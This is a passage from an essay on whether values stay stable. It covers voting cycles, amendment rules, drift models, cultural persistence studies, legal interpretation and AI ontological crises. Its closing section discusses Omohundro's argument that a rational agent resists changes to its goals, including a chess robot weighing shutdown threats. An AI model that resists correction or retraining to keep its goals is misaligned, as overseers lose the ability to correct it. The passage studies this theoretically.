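The charity currently provides care. Bo and Cy both prefer education, so a motion to switch passes two to one. The next year Ann and Bo vote to replace education with research, and the year after that Ann and Cy vote to replace research with care. The same three motions can then pass again. Each trustee has ranked the three purposes in the same order throughout, though anyone who watched only the charity's official purpose might think the trustees were fickle.

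The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the instability can be much worse than a cycle among three options. Suppose a policy sets two or more quantities, such as spending on care and on research, and each voter prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own ideal. Unless the voters' ideals are arranged with unusual symmetry, every policy can be beaten by some other, and a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Whoever decides the order of the votes could in principle obtain any result.

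For example, suppose three trustees are setting a budget. Ann wants to spend $3 million on care and $3 million on research, Bo wants $7 million and $3 million, and Cy wants $3 million and $7 million. They begin with a budget of $4 million for each purpose, and someone proposes the three changes below. The last three columns give the straight-line distance between each budget and each trustee's ideal.

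| Budget (care, research) | Who votes for it | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | Starting point | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 5.9, 5.9 | Bo and Cy | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 5.9, 0.2 | Ann and Bo | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | Ann and Cy | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 |

A majority of the trustees votes for each change, yet after three votes the charity has almost stopped working, and all three trustees are further from what they want than when they began.

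Real organisations seldom behave like this. One reason is that trustees who saw where the votes were heading could refuse the first proposal. Another, which Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed around 1980, is that procedures rule out most possible votes. In a legislature, each committee typically handles one subject, and other members may propose only amendments that concern it. If the charity votes on care and research spending separately, Ann and Cy can hold care at 3, and Ann and Bo can hold research at 3. A budget of 3 and 3 is then stable, but only because of the procedure, since Bo and Cy would both prefer 4 and 4 but may not propose changing the two figures together.

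The political scientist William Riker objected that people also vote on procedures. If Bo and Cy lose because of the committee system, they have a reason to abolish it, and the instability reappears in the choice of rules. Whether a purpose lasts may then depend on whether the rules for choosing it can survive a vote.

### Rules that would not vote themselves out

Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson gave an exact condition for this in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). They considered rules under which a change needs at least s votes. Such a rule is self-stable if no alternative rule could get s votes against it. In symbols, for every alternative rule s′,

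number of members who prefer s′ to s < s

Suppose a club of five decides by simple majority, so a change of rule needs three votes (s = 3). Two members like this rule, but the other three are cautious and would rather require unanimity. Those three have enough votes to change the rule, so simple majority is not self-stable in this club. After the change, the two who prefer majority rule would need five votes to restore it and have only two, so unanimity is self-stable. Self-stability resembles reflective stability in an individual agent, which could change its way of deciding but would choose not to.

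Barberà and Jackson showed that some groups have no self-stable rule, but that a stable arrangement always exists if a group may use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. This is because the group can require unanimity to change the rules, and then one member who likes the present rule best can block any change. Many constitutions have this two-level form, with simple majorities for ordinary laws and larger ones for amendments.

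The condition depends on what the present members want, so new members with other preferences can undo it. It also assumes that people who want to change a rule will follow the procedure for changing it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment. Under that rule, any one state could block a change indefinitely. In 1787 the delegates Congress had asked to revise the Articles instead wrote a new constitution, which would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so.

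## Does faster change make values less stable?

Visiting inspectors, strict amendment rules and a friend's reproach all pull values back towards where they were. The argument that values cannot stay stable assumes there is no such correction, so that drift grows in proportion to the speed of change. Including correction in the calculation changes that result.

### Pushes and corrections

Let x(t) be how far a value has moved from its starting point after t periods. In each period something corrects a share k of the deviation, events push the value a distance d in one direction, and chance adds a random amount:

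x(t + 1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + d + noise

If k is 0, the deviation grows by d every period, without limit. Noise alone would also carry the value away, though more slowly. (Kiley and Vaisey's two models of survey answers are extreme cases of this equation, with k = 0 for active updating and k = 1 for settled dispositions.)

Now suppose k = 0.2 and d = 1. Ignoring the noise, the deviation is 1 after one period, 1.8 after two and 2.44 after three. It levels off at 5, where the correction (0.2 × 5) equals the push. In general, the limit is d/k. Doubling the push doubles this limit to 10, so a more turbulent world makes the value less stable, but the deviation still levels off.

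The result also depends on whether correction speeds up along with the pushes. If there are twice as many pushes a year and the corrector works at its old pace, the deviation doubles. If the corrector also works twice as often, the value still settles at 5, but sooner. Rosa's claim that a faster pace of social change destabilises identity therefore requires that correction does not speed up to match.

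A corrector that responds only to the present deviation can never remove all of it, because at zero the correction would stop while the push continued. Engineers solve this with integral control, in which the correction also grows with the sum of all past deviations. If the corrector in the example also subtracts 1% of that running total each period, the deviation peaks at 3.9 after about ten periods, drops below 0.3 by the fiftieth, and then approaches zero. The total approaches 100, and 1% of that cancels the push. A religious order does something similar if it answers decades of growing luxury with strict new rules and keeps them after the luxury has gone. If the correction responds too strongly to past deviations, the value overshoots and swings back and forth.

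Fast change also differs from accelerating change. If the push grows by 0.01 every period and the corrector responds only to the present deviation, the deviation keeps growing. If the corrector also responds to the running total of past deviations, the deviation settles at 1.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats a value as a single number, and it assumes that the corrector removes the same share of a deviation however large it gets and never forgets the starting point. Suppose that people's idea of the original standard shifts 5% of the way towards current practice each period. With the same k and d, the gap people see between practice and the supposed standard grows to 4 and stays there. But the supposed standard then keeps moving by 0.2 every period, so after 500 periods it is about 100 away from the real one.

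### When copying errors overwhelm selection

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen described a case from early life in which stability fails completely. Molecules carried a genetic message, and the only check on errors was natural selection, which favours molecules that copy themselves faster.

Suppose a message has L letters, and each copy gets any given letter wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is Q = (1 − u)^L. The original message produces σ copies for every copy that a faulty version produces, and faulty versions practically never turn back into the original. If p is the original's share of the population, its share in the next round is

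σQp / (σp + 1 − p)

When the original is rare, the bottom line is close to 1, so its share is multiplied by σQ each round. It can recover from near-extinction only if σQ is greater than 1. Because (1 − u)^L is close to e^(−uL) when u is small, the condition is approximately

uL < ln σ

The left side is the average number of errors per copy. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, a message of 1,000 letters that replicates twice as fast as its rivals survives only if the error rate is below about 7 per 10,000 letters. At 5 per 10,000, 61% of copies are perfect and the original settles at 21% of the population. At 10 per 10,000, only 37% are perfect, and selection can no longer preserve the original even though it still replicates twice as fast. It makes only 0.74 perfect copies (2 × 0.37) for every copy a rival makes, so once it is rare, its share shrinks by about a quarter every round until it disappears.

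A longer message needs more accurate copying to survive. If each generation learns a creed point by point, and a faithful version spreads twice as well as a garbled one, a ten-point creed can survive an error rate of about 7% per point. A hundred-point creed can survive only about 0.7%. This may favour short values such as "be kind" over detailed codes.

Speed matters less directly, because the threshold is a limit on errors per copy. Copying more often brings the loss sooner but does not cause it. Rapid change could cause it in two ways, by making people teach less carefully or by reducing the advantage of the faithful version. If that advantage falls from 2 to 1.2, the tolerable number of errors per copy falls from 0.69 to 0.18. Hanson's worry that selection between cultures has weakened fits the second case.

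Unlike molecules, people can use reasoning and written records to reduce copying errors. A student who hears a garbled proverb can often work out what it should have been, and a monk can consult the founder's text instead of his teacher's memory of it. Computers use error-correcting codes for the same purpose.

### When tradition stops paying

Eigen's model counts every departure from the original as an error. But when the world changes, departing from the old way may be right. The anthropologists Alan Rogers and Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson built models of when it is better to copy one's elders and when it is better to find things out for oneself. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) uses a simple version of Rogers's model.

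People in each generation choose between two actions, such as planting one of two crops. Those who choose the action that suits the environment earn β, and those who choose the other lose β. Some people give up κ to investigate and always choose correctly, so they earn β − κ. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation and give up nothing to do so. Each generation has a probability Δ of a shock, after which the two environments are equally likely.

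Copying works well when most people investigate, because the person copied probably got it right. If everyone copied, nobody would ever check, and the inherited action would be right only by luck. The better-paid type has more children, so the population settles where both types earn the same. The share of traditionalists is then

(κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

or zero if Δ is at least κ/β. For example, with β = 10 and κ = 4:

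| Chance of a shock per generation | Share of traditionalists |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 40% or more | 0% |

This is a threshold in the speed of change itself, but it applies only to relying on tradition. Someone who investigates and finds that the old crop is still the best will plant it. The two actions are also only means to a payoff that everyone in every generation wants, so no final value changes in this model.

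Rogers noticed that because traditionalists end up doing just as well as investigators, the ability to copy leaves the population no better off than if everyone investigated. Boyd and Richerson replied that copying does make people better off on average if the same person can do both, investigating when it is easy and copying when it isn't. On their account, keeping most of a tradition can be part of adapting well.

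### Does an unstable climate weaken tradition?

Giuliano and Nunn tested the prediction that tradition matters less to people whose ancestors lived through more change. They used temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other evidence, and divided the years 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations. For each place, they measured how much the average temperature varied from one generation to the next. They then matched places to the ethnic groups that traditionally lived there.

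Respondents to the World Values Survey, which has run in many countries since 1981, rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble someone who thinks it important to follow family and religious customs. Across 74 countries, scores were 0.20 points lower for each additional standard deviation of climatic instability, or 36% of the standard deviation in scores between countries. Among people in the same country with different ancestry, the difference was only 0.08 points.

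Practices also seemed to persist less where ancestral climates had varied more. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a ten-percentage-point difference in women's employment in 1970 predicted a 6.6-point difference in 2012. In the country with the least stable ancestral climate, it predicted essentially no difference.

Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) challenged these results in a replication also titled *Understanding cultural persistence and change*. They compared the original article's descriptions of its analyses of individuals with the code and counted 26 mistakes, 14 of which they could correct. After the corrections, 9 of 17 main estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They did not retest the comparisons between countries.

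In *A Note on “Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change”*, a reply to an earlier version, Giuliano and Nunn (2024) maintained that their tables were correct and their conclusions unchanged. They objected especially to a correction that removes everyone living outside identified metropolitan areas, because it excludes rural Americans. They conceded that it greatly weakened one set of results, on whether Native Americans speak an Indigenous language at home, but it also cut the main sample for those results by 65%.

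Comparing countries raises a different problem, because neighbouring countries resemble each other in climate, wealth and customs, so 74 of them supply much less independent evidence than 74 unrelated cases would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) generated pairs of unrelated maps with realistic similarity between neighbours. A standard test found a significant connection in 38% of pairs, instead of the expected 5% or so. When they added simple controls for latitude and world region to one of Giuliano and Nunn's main regressions, the p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real connection) rose from 0.011 to 0.280. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove the effect; the data may be too weak to show it.

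Even if the effect is real, it gives mixed support to the claim that rapid change destabilises values. Giuliano and Nunn found no connection between ancestral climate and other standard measures of cultural values, including Schwartz's. The low regard for tradition would also be very durable, because it appears today in people whose ancestors lived in those climates before 1900, including some whose families have since moved to another continent.

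### German towns after the Black Death

*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) traces antisemitism in German towns through much greater upheavals, including the Reformation, the Thirty Years' War and the industrial revolution. When the plague reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, and people in many towns murdered their Jewish neighbours. The study compares 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the twentieth century. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns that had pogroms during the plague as in those that did not, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was one and a half times as high.

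The sixfold difference rests on few cases. Voigtländer and Voth report that 19 of the 20 towns with a pogrom in the 1920s had a record of medieval violence against Jews, so one more attack in a town without such a record would have roughly halved the ratio. The correlation between pogroms in the two periods was 0.17, so medieval violence accounts for about 3% of the variation between towns. The old hatred left a lasting trace, but this falls well short of proving that each town's attitudes stayed within a narrow limit. Geography does not seem to explain the trace, however. When Conley and Kelly added simple geographical controls, the p-value stayed at 0.012.

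Some towns renewed the hatred. Deggendorf in Bavaria celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968, and churches displayed sculptures that mocked them. In the model above, such customs act as a corrector, which preserves the starting value whether it is good or bad. Here they corrected any drift towards tolerance.

In the same study, Voigtländer and Voth tested directly whether speed matters by comparing the effect of a medieval pogrom in fast-growing and slow-growing cities, using 110 cities with early population figures. For a city of average growth between 1750 and 1933, a pogrom in 1349 was associated with a score 0.26 standard deviations higher on an index of twentieth-century antisemitism. Each additional standard deviation of growth reduced this difference by 0.43, enough to eliminate it. The association was also close to zero in Hanseatic League trading cities.

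This is some of the best evidence that rapid change stops values from being passed down, but it concerns places rather than individual people. Cities that grew fast did so because outsiders moved in, whereas before 1820 new arrivals made up only about 2% of a typical town's population per generation. A city's attitudes can therefore change quickly even if neither the old families nor the newcomers change their minds.

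### Modernisation

Economic development seems to push societies' values in a similar direction without erasing the differences between them. In *Modernization, cultural change, and the persistence of traditional values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) examined World Values Survey data from 65 societies with three quarters of the world's population. They found that development goes with a shift from absolute norms towards values that are more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory. But a society's values still reflected its Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist heritage. Societies that start from different points can all change while keeping much of their order relative to one another.

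Later rounds of the survey show that countries have also moved apart. Between 1981 and 2022, differences among 76 countries widened on 27 of 40 values. The spread of opinion on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. The share of people who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. A single worldwide push towards Western values would not produce this pattern.

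The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that faster change makes values less stable. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers shifted in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Yet several Asian economies, including China's and South Korea's, grew far faster than Western ones over the same decades. Most of the divergence had also occurred by the late 2000s, before smartphones and social media reached most of the world. Continental averages can hide large changes within individual countries, but speed alone does not easily explain why values moved most where economies were growing relatively slowly. A country's wealth may matter more than how fast it grows.

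### Is there a speed at which correction must fail?

In the simple model, no speed of change makes the value drift without limit, because the corrector removes a fixed share of any deviation, however large. Real correctors get tired or run out of money. If a corrector can undo at most 3 units per period, it can contain a push of 2 units per period, but a push of 4 moves the value at least 1 unit further away every period.

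A threshold can also appear when the corrector is other people. Boyd and Richerson studied conformist learning, in which people are disproportionately likely to adopt what the majority does. Suppose each young person looks at three random elders and follows the majority, and that afterwards some new influence makes a fixed fraction of those who adopted the tradition abandon it. If p is the share of elders who keep the tradition and m is the fraction who desert, the next generation's share is

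(1 − m)(3p² − 2p³)

Conformity helps a tradition while it has a majority, because some children who meet one dissenter still follow the other two elders. If everyone starts out keeping the tradition and 10% abandon it in each generation, the share who keep it settles at 83%. The tradition can survive a desertion rate of up to 11.1%. At 12% it eventually dies out, but slowly at first. Three quarters of people still keep it after ten generations and about half after 25, but fewer than 2% do by the 31st. Someone surveying the population in the tenth generation would see a large majority shrinking by less than one percentage point per generation, and little sign that the tradition would die out.

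The threshold also depends on how strong the correction is. If each young person consults five elders instead of three, the tradition can withstand about 16.5% desertion per generation. A particular method of correction may therefore fail above a certain speed of change, but this does not show that there is a speed at which every method must fail.

Some societies may have crossed such a threshold. Giuliano and Nunn mention Peri, a village on the island of Manus, and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which gave up their traditional practices for European customs within a generation of contact. They also mention the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century and turned to large-scale slavery and privateering. The people of Peri and Tikopia may have found new ways to get things they had always wanted, such as health or standing among their neighbours.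 This is harder to believe of the Puritans, unless they had cared more about profit than piety from the beginning.

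## Can an old value guide action in a situation nobody foresaw?

A monk can correct his teacher's errors by consulting the founder's text, but only if the text makes clear what he should do. The sixth-century Rule of St Benedict does not mention smartphones. Two abbots who revere it could disagree about whether monks may own them without either having misread it. A value might therefore keep its exact wording and still not be stable, because the wording leaves open what the value requires in new cases.

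### Vehicles in the park

The best-known legal example, which H. L. A. Hart introduced in 1958, is a rule banning vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the legal realists. Hart thought many of them exaggerated the uncertainty of law because they studied mainly difficult appeals. Cars clearly fall under the rule, in what Hart called its core. Bicycles and roller skates are in its "penumbra", where there are reasons both for and against calling them vehicles. However well a rule works in ordinary cases, at some point it is unclear whether it applies. Hart called this "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

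More careful drafting reduces the doubt but cannot remove it. Rules of interpretation cannot remove it either, because they consist of general words that themselves need interpreting. A deeper reason is that lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they have not decided what they want in all of them. The people who banned vehicles preferred a quiet park to one with cars. They never considered whether they also preferred quiet to the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. When the first toy car arrives, somebody has to choose, and in Hart's view the choice makes the original aim more definite.

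The park's managers could avoid later choices by defining "vehicle" now, for example as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart objects that this settles future cases "in the dark". That definition would keep out motorised wheelchairs, which the managers might have been glad to admit.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even the core of a rule's meaning was less secure than Hart believed. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could know whether the rule against vehicles covered it without knowing what the rule was for. If he was right, preserving a rule's words is never enough, and people must preserve its purpose too. But people also state purposes in general words. If the purpose is "peace in the park", it is unclear whether an ugly but silent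 truck disturbs it.

Some values leave much less open than others. Hart observed that a general rule against killing works because very few circumstances change how people judge a killing, and they can list most of the exceptions, such as self-defence. "Take reasonable care" leaves more open because what counts as reasonable varies enormously. A short value such as "be kind" is easier to pass on intact than a detailed code, but it leaves more for later generations to decide.

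### Plus and quus

Hart took it for granted that some cases are clear. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work an argument that threatens even those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it with an example from arithmetic. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

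x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. If they meant quus, 5 is the answer that follows their old rule. Kripke agreed that this suggestion is wild, but asked what fact about the person's past shows that it is false. Remembering an instruction, such as "put two heaps of marbles together and count them", does not help. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic can reply that by "count" the person meant "quount", which gives different results for large heaps.

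The same puzzle arises for values. A lifetime of truthfulness fits both the value "be honest" and the value "be honest on Earth and lie on Mars".

One reply appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways. On this view, a person means plus if they are disposed to give the sum when asked. Kripke raised three objections:

- A person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. They therefore fit both plus and a version of quus that differs only for those numbers.
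- Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix the rule, this person is correctly following a strange rule and not making a mistake.
- A disposition is a fact about what someone *will* answer, whereas a rule determines what they *should* answer.

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by saying that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same sort of thing there as here, but a person who could add such enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Jared Warren tried to meet the second objection by counting only what people do when they are clear-headed, since their share of wrong answers then tends towards zero. But according to the encyclopedia, this assumes that the sum is the right answer, which the sceptic disputes.

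The second objection is the most troubling for values. If reliable behaviour defines what an agent values, an official who always takes bribes when nobody is looking values fairness only in public, so he cannot be betraying a commitment to fairness when he takes them.

Kripke's own solution appeals to the community. He gave up looking for a fact that makes someone mean plus and asked when other people are justified in saying that he means it. They are justified, he answered, when the person's answers agree with theirs often enough. Someone who grew up alone on an island would have no such check, so whatever seemed right to him would be right. Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, and that whatever seemed right to the whole community would then be right. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker argued that a practice needs regular repetition over time but not a group of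 people. If agreement were the only standard, an abbey's monks could not be wrong about poverty even if they all came to think it allowed fine wine and private carriages.

John McDowell argued that the sceptic's puzzle comes from assuming that people must interpret a rule before they can apply it, whereas people with the right training simply apply it. David Lewis argued that addition is the more natural thing to mean, because quus changes arbitrarily when the numbers get big. Boghossian doubted that this idea of naturalness extends to mathematical functions. If it extends to values, a value against lying would still apply on Mars, but we couldn't use naturalness to decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle, because "things with wheels" and "things with engines" are both natural categories.

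Kripke's puzzle is poor evidence that values drift. If no fact determines what an agent's value used to require, then no fact determines whether the agent has departed from it. The puzzle would also arise in a world that never changed. Hart's example is more relevant to stability, because careful people who agree that 68 + 57 is 125 still disagree about whether a rule banning vehicles from a park applies to bicycles.

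### When a better model leaves a goal undefined

Even if a programmer tries to avoid vague words by giving a machine a mathematical goal, the goal still has to be about something, usually the states of the world that the machine's model contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such a model an ontology and describes the ontological crisis that can occur when the machine replaces it with a better one. Suppose a machine's model includes only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmer has defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

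De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one, and tests the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The translation works as follows:

1. Write down what each model predicts, both about where every move leads and about what the agent will see on each square.
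2. Guess which old square each new square corresponds to, using probabilities where the match is uncertain, and make a similar guess in the other direction.
3. Test the guesses. Start from a new square, translate it into the old model, predict the result of a move there, and translate the result back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in reverse, and for what the agent sees.
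4. Add up the mismatches and keep adjusting the guesses until no small change reduces the total.
5. Give each new square the average value of the old squares it might correspond to, weighted by probability.

In symbols, if φ(o | s) is the probability that new square s corresponds to old square o, then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

The table shows de Blanc's best translation, with the squares numbered from the left. The last column applies that translation to a different goal, which is to stand on old square 3.

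| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the method makes an arbitrary choice. Old square 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, square 3 is two steps from the left end and square 4 is one step from the right end. The translation ranks square 4 higher only because that makes the two models match well, not because of anything the programmer wanted.

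Even the original goal can be translated wrongly. If the programmer chose the right end because the fourth square had a charging socket, the translation sends the agent one square too far. As with Fuller's truck, the right answer depends on a purpose that nobody included in the rule.

De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc". The search found several translations, depending on its random starting point, and he reports the best of ten runs. A different measure of mismatch might favour another translation. The method also works only for models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones.

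An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its own perceptions, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people usually want the machine to change the world, and a machine whose only goal concerns its thermometer reading could warm the thermometer.

Some goals translate easily into a new picture of the world. A goal that involves temperature still makes sense in quantum theory, because physicists still use the concept and thermometers work as well as before. Other goals may have no translation. If someone worships Apollo for his own sake and then concludes that there are no gods, nothing in their new picture corresponds to what they cared about.

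### Three signs of drift

In practice, an institution that meets a new situation needs some way to tell a faithful application of its values from a departure. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, offers three reasons to suspect that an AI system's values have drifted after it learned something new:

- **Contradiction.** The original values were so clearly stated that any sensible listener would see that the system's new wishes contradict them.
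- **Rejection.** A less informed version of the system, given a short but faithful summary of the new wishes or the reasoning behind them, would be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- **Dependence on order.** The system's judgement depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else that it agrees should be irrelevant.

The last two suggest practical tests. Less informed copies can question the more informed one, and an institution can give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders. (It could also refuse to investigate unsettling ideas at all.)

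Courts face a similar problem when they apply old constitutions. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court had to apply it to phone records. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to supply location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, which the police narrowed to nine and then three before learning their names. One was Okello Chatrie. The Court had to decide whether getting his data from Google was a "search". The lower court's judges had split seven to seven.

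Originalists hold that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Most of them look for what its words meant to the public at the time, not for what its drafters expected, so old words can cover new inventions. They argue that judges have no authority to update a constitution, because that is the purpose of formal amendment. Supporters of a "living constitution" hold that its meaning properly develops through precedent and experience. They argue that each generation must judge for itself how to apply broad words like "unreasonable", and that amendment is too difficult to keep an eighteenth-century text up to date.

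Six of the nine justices concluded that the police had conducted a search, but they gave different reasons. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, relied on precedent and on the amendment's "basic purpose" of protecting privacy and security from arbitrary invasions by officials. Her reasoning is closer to the living-constitution approach. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result with reasoning closer to originalism. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), he began with the amendment's terms and considered the data Chatrie's own property. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The National Constitution Center's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* reports his objection that the decision protects information that other parties collect and own.

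Neither answer clearly contradicts the amendment. An originalist might see a conflict in a ruling against the police if the data belong to Google, because the text protects people's own papers and effects. A living constitutionalist might see one in a ruling for the police if it left them free to trace anybody's movements. But the fourteen judges split evenly, which suggests that sensible people disagree.

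The test of *rejection* depends on what a citizen of 1791 would think, and two faithful summaries of the same case could lead the citizen to different answers. The citizen might well call it a search if told that officials can find out where almost anyone was at any hour, but not if told that customers let a company record their movements and that officers with a warrant asked for an hour or two of the record. Originalists could also object that they want to know what the citizen's words meant, not how the citizen would have felt about phones. Living constitutionalists could object that someone who has never carried a phone is badly placed to judge.

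The two schools differ most over whether the order in which cases arise should affect the law. In the 1970s, in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, the Court held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a third party. In *Carpenter* (2018) it refused to extend this rule to records of which phone masts a phone had used, and Kagan's opinion built on that refusal. If smartphones had come first, the Court might never have adopted the 1970s rule. For an originalist this would be a warning sign, because the order of later cases cannot affect what words meant in 1791. A living constitutionalist thinks the order can matter, because courts should develop the law by learning from one case after another.

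The signs therefore cannot show which school is faithful to the amendment, because the schools disagree about what they should be faithful to. Finnveden and colleagues accept that what counts as drift depends on the goal.

### Finding the answer or choosing it

Hart's argument rules out one strong kind of stability, because no agent with limited foresight can adopt a value that settles every future case in advance. But bounded stability requires much less, and some cases are clear even when others are disputed. Officers who ransack a house are searching it on either theory of the constitution, and a bus is a vehicle whether or not a toy car counts as one. How far an old value can guide action depends on how many new cases resemble the ones its holders had in mind, so rapid change makes the problem worse by bringing more unfamiliar cases.

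In the remaining cases, the answer is partly a decision. Such a decision is not necessarily drift, which requires a change that the earlier agent would not have approved. If the people who banned vehicles had no view about toy cars, allowing toy cars does not override their views. But they may have had views about who should decide and on what grounds, and ignoring those views could count as drift.

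Small decisions can also add up to a large change. Suppose the park keeper admits motorised wheelchairs, then mobility scooters, electric bicycles, mopeds and finally motorcycles, each because it resembles the vehicle before it. Each step may seem reasonable, but Hart listed the motorcycle among the clear cases lawmakers would have had in mind from the beginning. The keeper would be more likely to notice the problem by comparing each new vehicle with those clear cases as well as with the last one admitted.

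## Would a rational agent keep its own goals?

An agent may be able to choose whether to keep its values, as well as work out what they require. Few people can change what they care about simply by deciding to, but a computer program that can edit its own code might be able to. According to one well-known argument, a rational agent normally wouldn't want to change its values.

### Gandhi and the pill

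The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the argument with an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist talked it into adopting the goal of burning books, it would start working against everything it had wanted. The reasoning runs:

1. A rational agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best.
2. When it decides whether to change its goals, it has to decide by the goals it has now.
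3. It is likelier to achieve a present goal if its future self still pursues it.
4. So it will normally refuse to change its goals.

The best-known example, which appears in *preference stability*, is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people and he thinks that would be bad. He is choosing by his present values, so the fact that he would later be pleased with the murders gives him no reason to take the pill.

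An agent that reasons like this changes its goal only if

E[U_now | change] > E[U_now | keep]

Here U_now is the agent's present utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. U_now appears on both sides.

The argument gives an agent as much reason to keep a narrow goal as a good one. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot that wants only to win chess games. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Ammann's Bob, who added compassion to his courage, would have had a similar reason to refuse if courage had been all he cared about and becoming compassionate had made him any less courageous.

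Some goals give an agent no reason to protect them. If an agent has a desire only about this afternoon, for instance, that desire gives it no reason to want anything in particular tomorrow. But the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are randomly selected, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them.

### When changing a goal serves it

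Omohundro describes three cases in which a rational agent might change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment at which the function stored inside it equals zero. It might also take up so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting the parts it doesn't use. The third case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. If an agent never wastes resources on revenge, others can attack it without fearing retaliation. If it makes itself want revenge and lets its enemies see the change, they may leave it alone.

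Threats and bargains can have the same effect. Omohundro suggests that a poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games, but there is a 90% chance that its owners will switch it off unless it agrees to spend half its time on checkers. It can expect 100 games of chess if it refuses and 500 if it agrees, so it should agree.

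These changes alter the agent's final values, but they are not value drift, because the agent approves of them beforehand. From then on the robot cares about checkers for its own sake and would resist having checkers taken away. A series of such bargains could leave the robot caring very little about chess, even though each version approved the next. Omohundro thinks a system would want to change its utility function only in rare and artificial situations. Such situations seem less rare among institutions, since a political party that drops revolution from its programme so that the police won't close it has made much the same bargain.

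An agent may also have to change its values to become rational. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without being better off. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such inconsistencies and to write their goals down as explicit utility functions. To become consistent, the traveller must give up at least one of the three preferences, and nothing in the preferences determines which. The argument for keeping one's goals therefore applies most clearly to an agent with consistent goals, which people often lack.

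### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

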